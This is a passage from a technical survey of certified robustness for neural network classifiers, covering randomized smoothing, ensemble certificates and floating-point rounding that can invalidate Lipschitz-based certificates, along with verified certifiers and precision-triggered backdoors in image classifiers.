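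### A different noise level for each input

The proof compares the probabilities at x and x + δ under the same σ. The best σ varies between inputs, so the proof doesn't hold if σ is chosen to maximize the radius for each input.

Suppose the certifier may choose σ = 0.25 or σ = 2 for the one-input network. At x = 0, σ = 0.25 gives class A with radius 0.96 and σ = 2 gives class B with radius 0.60, so the certifier chooses σ = 0.25. At x = 0.5, σ = 0.25 gives class A with radius 0.5 and σ = 2 gives class B with radius 0.65, so it chooses σ = 2. The Certificate at 0 is therefore false, because it covers every input within 0.96 of 0 with class A, but the certifier assigns 0.5 to class B.

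One repair is to divide the input space into regions in advance, fix σ within each region, and never certify beyond a region's border. If the region around 0 ended at 0.4, the radius there would be 0.4. Another repair is to store every certified region and make later answers agree with the stored regions. This preserves the guarantee, but the classifier's answers then depend on the order of the questions. If a user asks about x = 0 first, the system must then assign 0.5 to A, whereas if the user asks about 0.5 first, the system must assign 0 to B, because 0 lies within the certified radius of 0.65 around 0.5.

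A designer could also let σ vary slowly and include the variation in the proof, but for images σ could then vary only a little. In 3,072 dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 is close to 13.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.18. Raising σ by 5% raises the typical length to about 14.6. The two sets of noisy inputs hardly overlap, so a base classifier could assign one to A and the other to B.

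### Other norms in high dimensions

The Euclidean length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, so a Euclidean radius certified by smoothing also holds for ℓ1. For ℓ∞, one has to divide the radius by √d, where d is the number of input values. With Gaussian noise this is the best possible conversion, because the boundary of the half-space in the proof may be perpendicular to the direction in which every pixel changes equally. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the largest possible ℓ∞ radius is 1.9/388 ≈ 0.005, slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps.

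Changing the noise distribution cannot remove the dependence on √d. Let the noise have a root-mean-square size of s per pixel, and let v be a pattern of signs, +1 or −1 for each pixel. Let A be the average, over the d pixels, of each pixel's noise times its sign. Averaged over all sign patterns, the mean square of A is s²/d, because the products of different pixels cancel. So for at least one pattern v, the mean square of A is at most s²/d.

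An attacker who adds r times this v shifts the average by r. Suppose a base classifier answers A if the average is below r/2 and B otherwise. By Chebyshev's inequality, the noise moves the average across this threshold with probability at most 4s²/(dr²), both before and after the attack. For r = 20s/√d this bound is 1%, so on at least 99% of noisy copies the classifier answers A before the attack and B after it. A certifier that uses only the fact that p ≥ 0.99 cannot rule out this classifier, so it cannot certify r. Certifying changes of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image would require noise with a root-mean-square size above 0.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That much noise would hide most of the picture. A certifier could avoid this limit only by using more information about the base classifier than p.

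### Averaging the scores of several networks

A smoothed classifier takes a vote over one network's predictions on noisy copies of an input, while an ensemble averages the scores of different networks on the same input. If all the members predict the same class, the ensemble's robust radius is at least the smallest of theirs, as with the sum of two networks' scores, because a weighted average of positive margins is positive. The smallest of the members' certified radii is therefore a valid certificate for the ensemble.

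The guarantee can vanish when an ensemble's members disagree. Suppose two networks have margins for class A over class B of 1 + 0.1x and −1 + 0.1x. At x = 0, the first predicts A and the second predicts B, each with an exact radius of 10. Their equally weighted average is 0.1x, which is zero at x = 0, so the ensemble's radius is 0. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the margin is 0.02 + 0.1x and the radius is 0.2.

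Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) prove in *Certifying Ensembles* that weights with this effect exist whenever members disagree about the top class. The ensemble can also choose a class that no member chose. If two networks give three classes the scores (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so the ensemble chooses the third class.

### Sets of gradients in place of a Lipschitz constant

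To study ensembles more precisely, Petrov and colleagues generalise the Lipschitz constant. An ordinary constant limits the length of a function's gradient but ignores its direction. They use a bounded set S that contains every gradient the function can have, and define

ρ_S(δ) = the largest value of c·δ over all c in S.

A function f is S-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and y,

−ρ_S(x − y) ≤ f(y) − f(x) ≤ ρ_S(y − x).

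If S is the set of all vectors of length at most L, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. To certify a decision, they apply the definition to each competitor's score minus the predicted class's score. The decision holds for every δ with ρ_S(δ) below the corresponding margin.

Unlike a norm, ρ_S can take different values at δ and −δ. Suppose a margin equals 2 at the input and its slope always lies between −1 and 4. Moving right by a distance D lowers the margin by at most D, while moving left lowers it by at most 4D. These bounds certify input changes from −0.5 to 2, whereas the Lipschitz constant of 4 certifies only changes from −0.5 to 0.5.

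In one of their examples, two class scores have slopes of 0.1 and 0.3 up to x = 3, and 1.1 and 1.3 beyond it. At x = 2, the first class leads by 0.2. Adding the two Lipschitz constants, 1.1 and 1.3, gives a certified radius of 0.2/2.4, or about 0.08. Using the separate sets of slopes, {0.1, 1.1} and {0.3, 1.3}, certifies changes in x from −0.25 to about 0.17. But both slopes increase at the same point, so the second is always 0.2 larger than the first. Using this constant difference certifies every move to the left and moves of up to 1 to the right, which is the exact range.

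The gradients of a weighted ensemble lie in the weighted sum of its members' sets, so the ensemble's ρ_S is at most the weighted average of theirs. If the members agree on the top class and each certifies δ, the averaged margin is large enough for the ensemble to certify δ too.

### How much ensembles gain

An ensemble can also certify more than any of its members, but only in restricted circumstances. Suppose all members and all classes share the same gradient set, so that the certificate depends only on the gap between the top two scores. If every member has the same top class and the same runner-up, the ensemble's gap is the weighted average of the members' gaps and cannot exceed the largest.

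Different runners-up can help. Two members with scores (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) each have a gap of 0.2. Their average is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with a gap of 0.4, which doubles the certified radius. Petrov and colleagues prove that when scores are probabilities over K classes and the best member has gap r, the ensemble's gap is at most

r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

For r = 0.2 and K = 3 the limit is 0.4, which the example achieves. Ensembles help least when their members are already robust. For r = 0.9 the limit is below 0.95 however many classes there are, an improvement of less than 6%.

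Typical results are worse than the limit. Petrov and colleagues generated 1,000 random ensembles of two to four equally weighted members. In roughly half, the ensemble's gap was smaller than its least robust member's. This happened only when members disagreed about the top class. In tests on real networks, each ensemble had smaller certificates than its individual members on more than half of the inputs. These certificates are based on gradient sets, and Petrov and colleagues note that other verification methods might certify larger regions for the same ensembles.

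Requiring every member to agree would prevent the losses, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for using an ensemble. When all members predict the same class, the ensemble predicts it too, so it can improve accuracy only where members disagree. Those are the inputs where it may lose its members' guarantees.

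## Certificates under floating-point arithmetic

The certificates described so far are proofs about functions of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The usual format for neural networks, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The gap between neighbouring float32 numbers grows with their size, from about 0.00000012 just above 1 to 2 just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴).

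Rounding can affect a certificate through the network's computed scores or through the certifier's own arithmetic, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### A jump that no Lipschitz constant covers

Suppose a network with one input x gives class A a constant score of 1.5 and class B the score

ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴.

In real arithmetic, class B's score is x for every x above −2²⁴. The margin at x = 1 is therefore 0.5 and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so every change smaller than 0.5 is safe. In float32, 1 + 2²⁴ lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down to 2²⁴, so class B's score is 0. The next float32 number after 1 is about 1.00000012. Adding 2²⁴ to it gives a sum that rounds up to 2²⁴ + 2, so class B's score is 2 and the network predicts B. The certificate is therefore false for the float32 network, even though its proof is valid in real arithmetic.

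A larger Lipschitz constant does not fix this. The certificate relies on the margin falling by at most the constant times the distance between two inputs. This bound shrinks to zero as the inputs approach each other, but the jump stays the same size. Because float32 has finitely many numbers, the ratio of margin change to input distance does have a maximum, but in this network it is at least 2²⁴. Using that maximum as the constant would make the certified radius smaller than the gap between neighbouring inputs.

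Rounding can also break the monotonicity of a single activation function. In real arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that its float32 value falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

For inputs above −2²⁴, the scores x and ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ are the same function in real arithmetic but different functions in float32. A representation-invariant measure would have to give both scores the same value, so it could not be both sound for the second and precise for the first.

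### Verified code for an idealised network

Errors in the certifier's own arithmetic are easier to eliminate. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples inside computed certified radii even for linear models, whose certificates are exact in theory. They recommend interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

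Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used exact fractions instead, after finding several flaws in a published program for globally robust (GloRo) networks. One bug made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. Another made it compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small after they repeatedly halved one layer's weights and doubled the next layer's, which leaves the function unchanged. The program then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% on handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks produced adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the inputs it had certified.

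Tobler and colleagues' replacement is also a Lipschitz-based certifier. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about the code. On a digit classifier, the replacement certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, and attacks showed that at most another 1.72% could be robust.

### Approaching the spectral norm from above

The bug with the rescaled weights was in the program's power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm. Power iteration starts with a vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and returns how much M stretches the result. Even without bugs, power iteration is unsuitable for a certificate. M cannot stretch any vector by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below and makes the certified radius too large.

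The matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has spectral norm √45 ≈ 6.7082. Power iteration starting from (1, 0) gives successive estimates of 5, 6.672 and 6.7077. Starting from (1, −1), it gives √5 ≈ 2.24 at every step in exact arithmetic, because that vector is perpendicular to the direction M stretches most. A radius based on this estimate would be three times too large.

Gram iteration repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After n steps, it takes the Frobenius norm of the current matrix and undoes the squaring with n square roots. For the same M, this gives 7.071 after no steps, 6.729 after one and 6.7083 after two. The Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm, so every value is an upper bound, and stopping early gives a looser bound that is still sound.

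The entries would soon become huge, so Tobler and colleagues divide each new matrix by a bound on its Frobenius norm and truncate the entries to 16 decimal places. Truncation can lower the spectral norm, so the program adds the Frobenius norm of the removed part to compensate. For example, dividing MᵀM by 45.28 gives entries of about 0.552 and 0.442. Keeping only one decimal place would leave 0.5 and 0.4, with spectral norm 0.9. Multiplying by 45.28 would then give 40.8, which is below the true norm of 45. The removed part has a Frobenius norm of about 0.094, so the corrected bound is (0.9 + 0.094) × 45.28, which is just above 45.

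Exact fractions made this slow. The norms took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs.

### Counterexamples to verified certificates

Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes the network runs in real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that this assumption led two verifiers to issue false certificates. Those verifiers were complete, so they left no slack to absorb a rounding error. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the radius, but it was unclear whether that slack would be enough.

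Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues used. The first search looked for a certified input close to one that the float32 network classified differently. It started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary and then bisected back towards the image. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network, at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In float16, which keeps 11 significant bits, the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. The float32 radii are far too small to matter in practice, but a single pair disproves soundness.

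The second search tested whether a user would ever notice the problem, using only unmodified test images and the usual radii of 0.3 for digits, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. An attack searched within those radii for images that the float32 network classified differently, and found none for any certified test image. The attack could have missed some, but the result is plausible because rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

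Murray then let an adversary choose the weights. In the digit classifier, the adversary adds a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancels it with the biases of the output layer. Lipschitz constants do not depend on biases, so the certificates barely change, but the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST with a bias of three million, and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10 with a bias of four million. These counts are lower bounds, since the attack is not exhaustive. The danger is mainly to people who certify a network they obtained from someone else.

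### Adding a bound on rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-arithmetic margin and subtracts separate allowances for rounding. The decision holds throughout the ball of radius ε if, for every competing class,

computed margin − Lε − E₀ − E_ε > 0.

Here E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E_ε bounds it at every input in the ball. The proof needs E₀ to bound the real margin at the original input using the computed one, the Lipschitz constant to bound the real margin at the perturbed input, and E_ε to bound the computed margin there.

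The certifier finds these allowances layer by layer. If the error entering a layer is at most D, the error leaving it is at most αD + β. The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm. The term β covers the layer's own rounding errors, which grow with the size of its biases and inputs. The certifier also checks that no input in the ball can cause overflow, meaning a value too large for the format to hold.

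In the network with the bias of 2²⁴, a relative error of 2⁻²⁴ in adding the bias contributes 1 to the bound on the hidden layer's error, so E₀ and E_ε are each at least 1. The computed margin at x = 1 is 1.5, so the check correctly fails for every ε. Murray's certifier also rejected every counterexample from the searches. But it certified no images on the three networks with large biases, even though the attack had found no counterexample for thousands of them.

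The new check is still monotone, because Lε and E_ε both grow with ε. It is also still almost independent of the scale of the scores, because doubling all the scores doubles every term except a tiny allowance for numbers too close to zero to store accurately.

### What the proof assumes about the spectral norm

Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof does not construct the spectral norm. It assumes that a function N on matrices exists with these properties:

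- N(A) ≥ 0, N(0) = 0, and N(cA) = cN(A) for every c ≥ 0.
- N(A + B) ≤ N(A) + N(B).
- The length of Av is at most N(A) times the length of v.
- If no entry of A exceeds the matching entry of B in absolute value, with B non-negative, then N(A) ≤ N(B).
- N(A) is at most the Frobenius norm of A.
- N(AᵀA) = N(A)², and N(Aᵀ) = N(A).

Rounding in a matrix product acts like a small relative change to each weight, and the fourth property bounds its effect. Applying the third property one layer at a time gives the same bound for a network as submultiplicativity would, although submultiplicativity is not one of the listed properties.

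Three of the properties are enough to show that N is the spectral norm. The bound on the length of Av implies that N(A) is at least the spectral norm. The rule for AᵀA and the Frobenius bound imply that N(A) is at most every value that Gram iteration produces, and those values converge to the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm has every property except the rule for AᵀA. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix it is √2, but the rule would require √2 to equal 2.

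To speed up Gram iteration, Murray computes the matrix products in float64, which keeps 53 significant bits, and adds a bound on the rounding error at every step. Because N(Aᵀ) = N(A), the program can also use whichever of MᵀM and MMᵀ is smaller. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network then took 19.5 seconds, and they agreed with the exact-fraction results to about ten significant decimal digits.

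Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier's code but not the arithmetic of the network. Murray's certifier is based on a theory that covers this arithmetic, but its Python implementation is unverified.

### The cost in certified accuracy

Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verification system. GPUPoly uses linear bounds and can account for rounding in the network, whereas α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and most other leading verifiers assume real arithmetic. The table gives certified robust accuracy. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

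| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
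| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | not tested | not tested |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while Lε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input has a norm about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. Network size does not explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10, because the two networks have the same hidden layers.

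The measurements come from running the same network in float64 before deployment. The certifier uses them to replace some of its worst-case estimates with the measured size of the hidden values and the measured difference between the float32 values and the much more accurate float64 ones. On CIFAR-10, this recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

GPUPoly loses more because it widens its bounds at every multiplication in the backward calculation, and the widening compounds. The comparison favours GPUPoly because it had to certify only an ℓ∞ box inside each ℓ2 ball, and because Murray modified it to account for less rounding error than float32 causes. GPUPoly's own float32 mode certified at most 0.02% of images on every network except the MNIST one. However, all the networks had been trained for Lipschitz certificates, which favours Murray's method.

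### When the order of additions changes the answer

Evaluated from left to right in float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order of operations can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations within a tolerance, also lists merged operations and scheduling changes as reasons why results vary. A deployed network may therefore give different outputs for the same input, in which case it is not a single function.

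In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to build an attack. They added neurons to a digit classifier that sum constants like these and activate a backdoor if the result shows that the sum was computed in a particular order or precision. On one graphics processor, one of the altered networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

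All ten verifier configurations they tested detected that backdoor. None detected the backdoor triggered by a different precision. They also all missed the hardest of the backdoors triggered by the order of operations, although that backdoor never activated in the eight environments tested. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds with outward rounding are sound for a deployed network if the bounds are computed with the same precision and exact order of operations as the network. If the order is unknown, the bounds can miss possible outputs. The researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

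Murray's allowance for rounding avoids that search because it holds for every order of additions within a matrix product, although the Rocq proof covers only the sequential order. The allowance does not cover merged operations or specialised low-precision hardware. It is also too large for float16, in which Murray's certifier certified nothing. This is a serious limitation because Manino and colleagues note that hardware accelerators may favour formats with 16 or even 8 bits.

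An alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, including its order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs containing neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%.
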